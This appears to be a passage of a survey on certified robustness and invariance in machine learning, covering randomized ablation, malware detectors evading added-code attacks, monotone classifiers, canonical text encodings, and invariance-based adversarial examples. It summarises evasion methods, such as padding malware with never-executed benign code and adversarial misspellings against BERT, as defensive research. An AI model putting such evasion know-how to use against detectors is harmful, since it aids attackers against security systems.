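The certificates are statistical because they rely on probabilities estimated from samples. Li and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.1%, whereas interval bounds and DeepG give proofs with no such error probability. Sampling 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles would also take more than 5 million forward passes for one CIFAR-10 picture. The program avoids most of these passes by moving on as soon as an angle is clearly safe and stopping as soon as one fails. It usually took less than 200 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

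### Certificates against a few changed pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019) returned to the attacker who can change only a few features in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Like FDROP, their method removes features, but at random, and at test time as well as in training. The network classifies many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels left, and the most common class is the final prediction.

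If the attacker changes r of the d pixels and each copy keeps k, the share of copies that contain at least one changed pixel is

1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For a digit with 784 pixels, copies that keep 45 and an attacker who changes 8, this share is about 38%. The other 62% of the copies are exactly as they would have been without the attack. A class that wins more than 88% of the votes on the original picture therefore keeps its majority, whatever values the attacker gives the 8 pixels. Nobody has to search for the worst change, so the method works with any network.

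Levine and Feizi's median certificate covers 8 changed pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A method from the same period that replaced pixels with random values, instead of removing them, had median certificates of 4 and 1. Against actual attacks on MNIST, the median image withstood changes to 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence, but accuracy was about 2.3% lower.

The guarantee is narrow for photographs, since 16 pixels are about 0.03% of a typical ImageNet input. It also doesn't cover rotation, which can change nearly every pixel. Like every certificate, it proves only that the answer stays the same. If a permitted change alters the true class, keeping the same answer is a mistake. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines this conflict.

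## From 2016: programs and texts changed without changing their function or meaning

A malicious program that still does the same thing is just as malicious, however much its file has changed. Replacing a word with a synonym preserves a sentence's meaning almost as reliably. These invariances are exact or nearly exact even for large changes, unlike a digit's invariance to rotation. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that people don't look at a program file the way they look at a photograph, so the attacker has little reason to keep the changes small.

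### What a real file can carry

A malware detector usually classifies a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, rather than the file itself. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish the problem space of real objects from the feature space of the lists of numbers that the classifier receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list x = φ(z).

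FDROP's opponent works in feature space, setting features to zero whether or not any real email would produce the resulting list. This matters little for photographs, because an attacker can set almost any pixel to almost any value. It matters more for programs, because the feature map φ has no inverse. Many programs share the same features, and many lists of features belong to no working program.

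Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on a change to a real object.

| Constraint | What it means for a program |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the edit automatically, for example by only adding code |
| Preserved semantics | The program still does the same thing |
| Plausibility | An analyst would take it for a genuine program |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code |

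The invariance in this task is that a program's class stays the same when its semantics are preserved. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics by a set of tests that both the original and the modified program must pass. The invariance is exact in principle, but in practice an attacker or a researcher can check it only in part.

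Meeting these constraints usually changes more features than the attacker wanted. If δ is the intended change to the features, the real object ends up with

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where T is the edit and η contains the side-effect features. For example, the attacker may want a feature that lowers the detector's score by 0.4, but the code that carries it may also bring in features that raise the score by 0.1. The net effect is then a fall of 0.3. Side effects can also help the attacker, and it is generally impossible to calculate them in advance for every program.

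An attack on a real program can succeed only if some permitted change to the program's feature list would fool the classifier. But a changed list that fools the classifier may not match any working program. Training in feature space is therefore safe if its transformation set includes every feature change that can be made to a real program, though it may be too cautious. FDROP does not meet this condition for malware, because it covers deleted features and an attacker can add code more easily than remove it.

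### Limits on the weight of each feature

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, worked on Drebin, a detector that examines Android apps without running them. Drebin records which permissions, system functions, network addresses and similar items occur in an app, and classifies the resulting list of zeros and ones with a linear SVM. Their version, Sec-SVM, keeps the SVM's objective but limits every weight:

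lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

Dekel and colleagues used a cap for the same reason, to keep any single feature from mattering too much. But here the limits can differ between features and between positive and negative weights.

The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Out of more than a million features, Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 that differed most in frequency between the two classes. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew all the weights, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, and Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so each change shifted Sec-SVM's score less.

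They also tested apps that a commercial tool had disguised without targeting any particular detector. Every detector that used the full set of features still caught at least 90% of them. Renaming an app's own components had little effect because Drebin relies mainly on the names of Android's system functions, which an app cannot change. In another simulation, the attacker changed so many features that the malware's lists became almost indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. No learning algorithm can then separate the classes, because the features no longer contain the necessary information.

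Demontis and colleagues had expected that it would be difficult to change many features without breaking the app. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their attack only added material from harmless apps, and the added code never ran, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. Excluding apps on which their software crashed, every modified app evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds.

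Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading the ordinary SVM, but the two sets of finished apps differed little in size and other statistics. A single piece of added code can carry many features. Counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues had done, therefore overestimates the extra work the weight limits create for a real attacker.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

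Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, took advantage of the fact that adding something to a program is usually easier than removing it. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is smaller in x′ than in x. A detector f, with the answer 1 for malware and 0 for harmless, is monotone if x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). When every feature can only rise as content is added, two lines prove that additions cannot hide malware:

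Adding content gives x ≤ x′, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).

If f(x) = 1, then f(x′) = 1.

The proof holds however much content the attacker adds, and even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. The designer also does not need to search for the worst addition.

A linear classifier is monotone if it has no negative weights, so Sec-SVM becomes monotone if every lower limit on its weights is zero. Suppose a spam filter gives "cheap", "pills" and "order" weights of ½ each and gives some innocent words weights of −0.3 each. A message with the three suspicious words scores 1.5, and adding six innocent words lowers its score to −0.3. This is the good-word attack of Lowd and Meek, which FSCALE did not cover. If the negative weights become zero, the score stays at 1.5 however many innocent words the spammer adds. But a pharmacist's legitimate message about an order of cheap pills also scores 1.5,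 and its innocent words no longer lower that score.

Incer and colleagues had to choose features that an attacker could easily change in only one direction. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's digital signature from a program but cannot easily obtain one, so they reversed the signature features, making each 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped other features, such as the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can change these freely. About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained.

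Incer and colleagues used scans of 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one caught 61.9% with 1.0%. They call this difference of about 13 points the "cost of security". The monotone detector also had only half the features, and they did not measure how much of the difference came from that and how much from monotonicity.

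The gap between the monotone and ordinary detectors also narrowed as they aged. Of those trained on scans from before March 2013, the monotone detector at first caught 57% of malware and the ordinary one caught 68%. On programs from June 2014, they caught 44% and 47% respectively, with more false alarms than before.

Flagging a program if either detector does, with both set to raise fewer false alarms, recovers most of the lost accuracy. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%. An attacker cannot hide those programs by adding to them, but could still disguise the other 17%.

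Microsoft credits Incer and colleagues with proposing the technique for malware, and says attackers routinely add harmless features to malicious files. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to logs of a running program, so a new line in the log can only make the program look more suspicious. Retraining on disguised files is an alternative, but *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that this had drastically increased false alarms in earlier work.

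### A monotone classifier needs monotone features

The two-line proof fails if adding content can lower a feature's value. Many detectors use proportions, such as the share of a file's text that consists of one character, and adding other text lowers that share. Gimenez and colleagues therefore require that the attacker's changes never lower a feature and that the classifier's score never fall when a feature rises.

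They compared EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features that includes such proportions, with 40 features they chose because their values are hard to lower. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious programs, allowing each attack 60 seconds. The table gives each detector's AUC, or ranking accuracy, and the share of the 200 programs that no attack disguised.

| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER |
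|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone versions were less accurate and no harder to evade. On the 40 chosen features, every attack failed against both the ordinary network and its monotone version, and the ordinary network was far more accurate. These attacks were evidently too weak to show any benefit from the guarantee, which also covers stronger attacks that stay within the same rules.

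Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. This holds because, in the extreme case, the robust detector's own output can be the only feature. An attacker cannot change that output from 1 to 0, so the feature can only rise. The theorem guarantees that good features exist whenever a good robust detector does, but it doesn't show how to find them.

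### Keeping the most suspicious evidence

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) aim to reduce the accuracy lost with monotone detection. They observe that linear detectors and standard neural networks add up the contributions of an app's features, so enough harmless features can outweigh the suspicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, takes a maximum instead of a sum.

A text encoder first turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts that list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value that any feature in the app produces. If S is the app's set of features, o is the added set and r is the resulting list of 200 maxima, then

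r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

where the maximum is taken position by position. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights, so it cannot fall when features are added. Only this last step needs the restriction. The small network before it can have weights of either sign, which gives MalSets more freedom than a network with no negative weights anywhere.

The encoder, an OpenAI model trained on general text, also allows MalSets to use names missing from its training data. Detectors such as Drebin ignore any feature outside the vocabulary fixed in training, and 85% of the distinct names in the test period did not occur in the training year.

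Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google's app store, dated from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the 2021 apps, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured the results from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker knew the detector completely and could make up to 100 additions to an app. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

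| Detector | F1 without attack | Detected malware that the attack disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 100% |
| Drebin without negative weights | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 100% |
| Neural network without negative weights | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets without the restriction on the last step | 48.1% | 96.5% |
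| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

MalSets is about as accurate as the ordinary neural network, and additions never defeat it. However, the restriction makes it score almost 10 points lower than the unrestricted version. That version used the same text encoder and was still vulnerable, so a language model's knowledge of feature names did not protect it. Three other encoders gave similar accuracy and vulnerability.

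Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when it could use every name.

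Monthly retraining narrows MalSets' advantage. When the attacked apps were among those available for labelling, the share that evaded the unrestricted version fell to 24.5%, and that version's F1 was 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. When a more careful attacker disguised the apps so that they were unlikely to be selected for labelling, the unrestricted version's F1 fell to 30.3%. MalSets resists additions without retraining, but its guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or encrypt suspicious features.

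### Reducing equivalent inputs to one form

Programs often have several ways to do the same thing. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so neither count is monotone, but their sum does not change. Incer and colleagues had dealt with one such case by merging two ways of loading the same library into a single feature, much as Li and Vorobeychik had merged interchangeable words in 2014.

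Gimenez and colleagues built ERDALT, a system that learns such sums from 1,033 examples of altered programs. Its first layer must combine the features so that no known change lowers any combination, and a monotone network classifies the result. On EMBER features, it resisted the attacks on 96.0% of programs, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network, and its AUC was slightly higher at 93.0%. A simpler method stopped all the attacks, with an AUC of 95.2%. It discarded every feature that the example attacks had lowered, then trained an ordinary random forest (a vote among many decision trees). Both methods learn from examples of attacks, so neither is guaranteed to resist kinds of change that the examples lack.

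The general version of this defence is the canonical form. An encoding function α produces it, and a classifier g sees only the result. If x and x′ are equivalent and α gives them the same form, then

α(x) = α(x′), so g(α(x)) = g(α(x′))

The invariance is exact for any classifier g, including a neural network.

Renaming the variables in source code does not change what the code does. For example, the lines "total = price + tax" and "a = b + c" do the same calculation. An encoder that numbers the variables in order of appearance turns both into "v1 = v2 + v3", so a classifier that receives only the encoded line must treat them alike. But the encoder also removes the original names, which might have shown that a program handles passwords.

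How much this loss matters depends on the task. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an attack on classifiers that identify who wrote a program. The attack changes the code's style but not what the code does, and its designers asked developers whether the result looked human-written. These changes don't alter who the true author is, so this is a task invariance too. But the choice of names is part of an author's style, so an encoder that removes it also removes evidence the classifier needs.

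### Misspellings and synonyms

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applied canonical forms to misspelt text. The attacker may make one error in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two adjacent letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

Complete invariance requires any two words that share a misspelling to have the same code. Deleting the n from "aunt" gives "aut", and so does inserting a u into "at". The encoder gives "aut" the same code whichever word the writer meant, so "at" and "aunt" must share that code. "At" also shares the misspelling "aet" with "abet", and "abet" shares "abot" with "about", so "at" and "about" must have the same code even though they share no misspelling.

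An encoder that gave every sentence the same code would be perfectly invariant but useless. Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability, meaning that misspellings rarely change the code, and fidelity, meaning that different words keep different codes. They compromise by giving common words such as "at" and "about" different codes and accepting that misspelling a rare word such as "abet" may change its code. If several words share a misspelling, it gets the code of the most common of them.

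They tested the encodings on six tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, using Google's language model BERT, which they trained further as a classifier. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Correct spelling | Misspellings chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with four random misspelt copies of each example | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
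| Complete merging, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Compromise encoding, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first three figures in the last column come from a limited search, so a stronger attack could lower them further. The last two are exact worst cases, because the misspelt versions of a sentence usually have only a few different codes and the program can run the classifier on each one. For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted misspelling produced the same code. The encoding lowers accuracy on correctly spelt text by about 10 points, but gives a large and provable gain in accuracy under attack.

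BERT is an old model, but the equation for canonical forms also applies to a current language model that receives only the encoded text. If the model samples its answers, their distribution stays the same, although two runs may still give different answers. Results for BERT cannot show how much accuracy a current model would lose through the encoding.

Jones and colleagues also considered an attacker who may rearrange the inner letters of each word in any order. Complete merging gave a worst-case accuracy of 81.4% against this attacker, much better than against misspellings, probably because the two kinds of change connect words differently. Rearrangements form a group, so they divide words into separate orbits, and two words merge only if they are rearrangements of each other, such as "form" and "from". Single misspellings do not form a group, and chains of them link many unrelated words.

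According to Pierazzi and colleagues, researchers usually check that a synonym attack has kept the meaning by limiting the number of edits or by asking people to read the results. Jones and colleagues write that their method extends easily to synonyms, but they did not test this extension. Synonyms form chains too, since "inexpensive" can mean "cheap" and "cheap" can mean "shoddy". Merging the whole chain would give "inexpensive" and "shoddy" the same code. A classifier of hotel reviews could then not distinguish "an inexpensive room" from "a shoddy room", although one is praise and the other a complaint.

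## From 2018: classifiers that ignore too much

A hotel-review classifier should change its answer when "an inexpensive room" is replaced with "a shoddy room". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the failure to do so excessive invariance. An attacker could exploit it in an image filter by altering a permitted picture until people see prohibited content in it, even though the filter still lets it through.

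### The labelling oracle

To define the failure, Jacobsen and colleagues compare the classifier with a labelling oracle, a function that returns the true class c(x) of any input x. In experiments, a group of people stands in for the oracle. An invariance-based adversarial example made from x is an input x\* for which

f(x\*) = f(x), but c(x\*) ≠ c(x)

In the attacks described so far, the answer changed and the true class stayed the same.

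The 2018 definition puts no limit on the size of the change, so the same input can fit both descriptions. Suppose a classifier misreads a certain 4 as an 8. Compared with a 4 that it reads correctly, the class is the same and the answer differs. Compared with a genuine 8, the answer is the same and the class differs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues therefore also require that

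‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

for a chosen limit ε. Their oracle can also answer that a picture shows no digit at all, and such pictures do not count.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a network that can run backwards. Ordinary networks discard information from layer to layer, but this one keeps all of it. Some of its final values, z_s, are the class scores, and the rest, z_n, play no part in the answer. Combining the scores from picture A with the unused values from picture B and running the network backwards gives a new picture:

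x\* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

On ImageNet, the new picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as A for all 1,000 classes. The network's error was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search had the same effect on an ordinary network.

### Why no radius is right

Training against noise teaches a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a radius ε of each training example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) starts with the extreme case of a classifier that always gives the same answer. No noise can change its answer, but it ignores every change of class.

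Their next example is a nearly perfect classifier that tells points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and this one flaw causes both kinds of failure. An attacker can take an inner point and add 0.83 in the ignored coordinates. This puts the point on the outer sphere, since 1² + 0.83² ≈ 1.3², but the classifier's output stays the same. An attacker can also slide an outer point along its sphere, moving some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until it is classified as an inner point.

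Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument that training with a radius cannot prevent both. They call a distance aligned with the true classes if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class, and let x₂ be the result of that change. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input x₁ of the same class as x is at least as far away as x₂. There are then two possibilities:

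- If the radius is smaller than ε\*(x), training does not cover x₁, so a harmless change may still fool the classifier.
- If the radius is ε\*(x) or larger, training covers x₂ and demands the label of x for it, which is wrong.

In one of their pictures, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose that shifting the same 3 sideways changes 80 pixels. If the classifier must keep its answer only for changes of up to 15 pixels, the shifted 3 is unprotected. Raising the limit to 80 protects it but also requires the classifier to read the 5 as a 3. Setting a separate limit for each picture does not help, because both changes start from the same picture.

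A classifier can still label both x₁ and x₂ correctly, as people do. The argument shows only that robustness within a radius cannot guarantee this.

A better distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance, a designer could store one example of each class and correctly give every new input the label of the closest example, because inputs of the same class are closer to each other than to inputs of other classes. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs that it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

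Alignment is demanding, however, because it requires every 3, in anyone's handwriting, to be closer to a given 3 than any 8 is. A designer who only wants a safe set of transformations needs a much weaker condition, that none of them changes the class.

### Digits that changed class

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, the only image task on which networks could withstand fairly large amounts of noise. A program compared each of 100 test digits with training digits of other classes. It shifted, sheared and resized the training digits, and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, to find the closest match. It then grouped the differing pixels into regions and tried changing only some of the regions. It selected among the results using a generative network, which estimates how plausible a picture is as a given digit. The successful pictures differed from the originals in 26 of the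 784 pixels on average.

A second version could alter every pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range, moving it towards its value in a digit of another class. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Made by program | Made by hand |
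|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When automatically generated changes of size 0.4 led people to give a picture a new label, an undefended network gave that new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a defended network, did so only 8% of the time, although it was 60% accurate against noise attacks of the same size. The undefended network's accuracy against those noise attacks was zero, so neither network withstood both kinds of change.

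The most striking case is a certified network, whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make its output differ from the original label. It agreed with people on 63% of all the automated pictures at this limit (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. People changed their label on 37% and 88% of these pictures, respectively, so a classifier that always returned the original label would score almost exactly the same. The proof is still correct, because it concerns only the original labels.

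Training with a small radius does not fully prevent this. Even networks trained against noise of up to 0.2 did worse than the undefended network on pictures altered by 0.3 or more.

A classifier that ignores too much can still score well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true class. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class only 50.5% of the time in general. Suppose someone removes unusual examples from the data set, and this raises the match to 95%. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then about 95% accurate, and noise of up to 0.99 cannot change its answer, even though noise just above 0.5 can reverse the true class. MNIST has such features too. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 there, though presumably not in handwriting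 generally.

### When the invariance is exact

The trade-off arises because the transformation set contains changes of class, much like the deletions in FDROP that made a 9 look like a 7. If every change s in S really keeps the class, a classifier that is right about x and invariant to S is also right about s(x):

f(s(x)) = f(x) = c(x) = c(s(x))

S can then contain no invariance-based adversarial example of x. Code that never runs does not make a malicious program harmless, so a detector can safely ignore it. Monotone detectors can also respond when someone adds malicious code to a harmless program, because monotonicity only prevents added code from lowering the score.

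Real attackers and sensors often combine an exact symmetry with noise. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore measure the distance between two inputs after aligning them as well as possible:

d̂(x, x′) = min over g in the group of d(x, g x′)

A molecule turned by 180 degrees is still the same molecule, so its distance from the original should be zero. Simply enlarging the radius would not achieve this, because a radius large enough to include the turned molecule would also include different molecules. But suppose a classifier is exactly invariant to the group and keeps its answer for every x′ within ε of x. Then

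f(g x′) = f(x′) = f(x)

An ordinary certificate for noise therefore also covers noise followed by any rotation. Schuchardt and colleagues warn that the group has to suit the task. The noise is still bounded by a radius, and the original conflict returns if that radius is large enough for the noise to change the class.

Other researchers have objected to the related claim that robustness must reduce accuracy. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For most nodes, the usual sets of permitted changes included many graphs in which the true class had changed, and every network they tested kept its original prediction beyond that point. When they counted only changes that preserve the true class, they proved there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy for classifying a newly added node.

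*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the usual training objective, which pushes the classifier to give the same probabilities throughout the radius. If a picture of a 4 is blurred, the true probability that it shows a 4 might fall from 95% to 70%. The most likely class is still 4, but a classifier that still gives 95% is wrong. The paper proposes an objective that lets the predicted probabilities change with the true ones. It acknowledges that too little training data can still cause a trade-off.

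### Training a classifier to notice

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed excessive invariance on cross-entropy, the standard training loss for networks. This loss rewards class scores that predict the label, but gives the network no reason to use all the evidence. If either the loop or the tail is enough to recognise every 9 in the training data, the network can ignore the other. Their alternative, proposed in 2018, adds a second classifier that tries to read the class from the unused values z_n, and trains the network to make it fail. Because the network loses no information, the total information about the class y is fixed:

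I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

Reducing the first term on the right must raise the second. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the class scores then keep all the information about the class, even under attack. The proof assumes that the attack does not make the unused values more informative, and that the two sets of values do not become informative only in combination. The method also needs a network that can run backwards.

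Data augmentation is simpler. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that they had slightly rotated and shifted, then altered with noise. These networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained with noise alone. But when the noise was large, they still did worse than an undefended network.

Designers can also train on invariance-based examples directly, provided the labels are right. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made 500 such digits with the 2020 program. When they retrained an ordinary network using the program's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They then asked ten people to label the digits. The table shows the results with these new labels, using 100 test pictures for each kind of attack.

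| Training | Unaltered digits | Noise attack | Digits that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Noise | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Noise, then changed digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gives the best balance, but the network still recognises fewer of the changed digits than the ordinary one. This training also needs people to label the examples, which would be expensive for a large collection of photographs. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, instead try to align the network's predictions with the oracle's during training. They reported the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range, some of which alter the true class.

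### Larger image models

The standard radius on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, is 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that classified 73.7% of 10,000 test pictures correctly under attack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then looked at the 2,629 pictures it got wrong. They could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

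So even within the standard radius, some changes alter the class, although three raters are a very small sample. The network changed its answer along with the people, so these pictures are not examples of excessive invariance. The error is in the benchmark, which still counts the old label as correct. Without the 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5%.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested people on larger photographs of nine kinds of animal. It used a noise-trained network to compute changes with a Euclidean length of up to 30. Random noise of that size does not affect people's answers, but with computed changes of length 30, people chose the original animal only about 10% of the time. When the change targeted a particular animal, they chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A training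 radius of 30 would clearly be too large for this task, but the network's was only 3. It also took changes about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as those of similar networks, so these networks were still too sensitive rather than too invariant.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to gradually change one picture into another without changing the network's answer. Each step moves towards the target picture but leaves out the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence. In one example, a picture of a goose was changed until it looked like a terrier, and the network still called it a goose. For an ordinary network, the final picture differs from the target picture only by faint noise, so this is also a standard noise attack on the picture of the terrier.

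Their comparison of whole regions is more informative. They mixed a source picture with two such transformed pictures in many proportions and measured the average confidence in the source class. Noise training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for a ResNet-50 network but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer. The MNIST result therefore does not hold for every network design.

Noise training can make a network's internal invariances more like those of people. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Feather and colleagues (2023) generated pictures that produce the same activity in a chosen layer as a real photograph. People could hardly recognise those from deep layers. Noise training reduced this mismatch with human perception more than any other method, but did not eliminate it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances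 Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that pictures from the late layers of single networks remain unrecognisable, and *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) again finds that noise-trained networks match human perception better, but incompletely. These studies measure what hidden layers ignore when changes have no size limit, whereas Tramèr and colleagues measured networks' final answers when changes were limited.

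Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures without changing the network's original label for any of them. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures, and a pilot study with five people also found a gap between human and network recognition. Training with noise did not reduce the attack's success. However, many of the altered pictures become coloured noise and show no class, so a classifier that must choose among ten classes has no correct answer to give.

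### Words that reverse the meaning

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the trade-off in text as well. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, while replacing it with an antonym usually changes it. The table gives the success rates of attacks that use each kind of replacement, so lower is better.

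| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | Random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Random synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Balanced training moves a sentence's internal representation closer to that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. It loses much of the protection against synonyms, but accuracy on unaltered sentences hardly changes. The designer must also list changes that do alter the class. This list is never exact, because replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather may not change the class.

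Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six language models on 50 programming problems after changing single words, such as "max" to "min". They ran each answer against the tests for the original problem, so an answer that passed had ignored the change. Only 54% of answers failed these tests, and some of those may have been faulty programs. The share that failed rose to 66% when a neutral name replaced the function's descriptive name. Versions of the models that reason before answering did no better. All six models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

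Models that process both pictures and text can make the same mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models answered yes-or-no questions about seven kinds of familiar subject, such as whether an animal in a picture had four legs. They were always right about the original pictures, but their average accuracy on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs, was 25%. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on counting the parts of familiar things. Their accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people remained almost perfect. Most wrong answers were the usual number, and letting the models reason made them rely more on the picture. This invariance comes from knowledge of what things normally look like, not from training against attacks, so it is not evidence for the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

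## From 2019: what a known invariance saves in data and costs in computation

If every change in S keeps the class, one labelled example gives the label of every input in its orbit. The designer therefore needs fewer labelled examples, but has to find a classifier that gives every input in an orbit the same label, which can take far more computation. Since 2019, learning theorists have worked out how large both effects can be.

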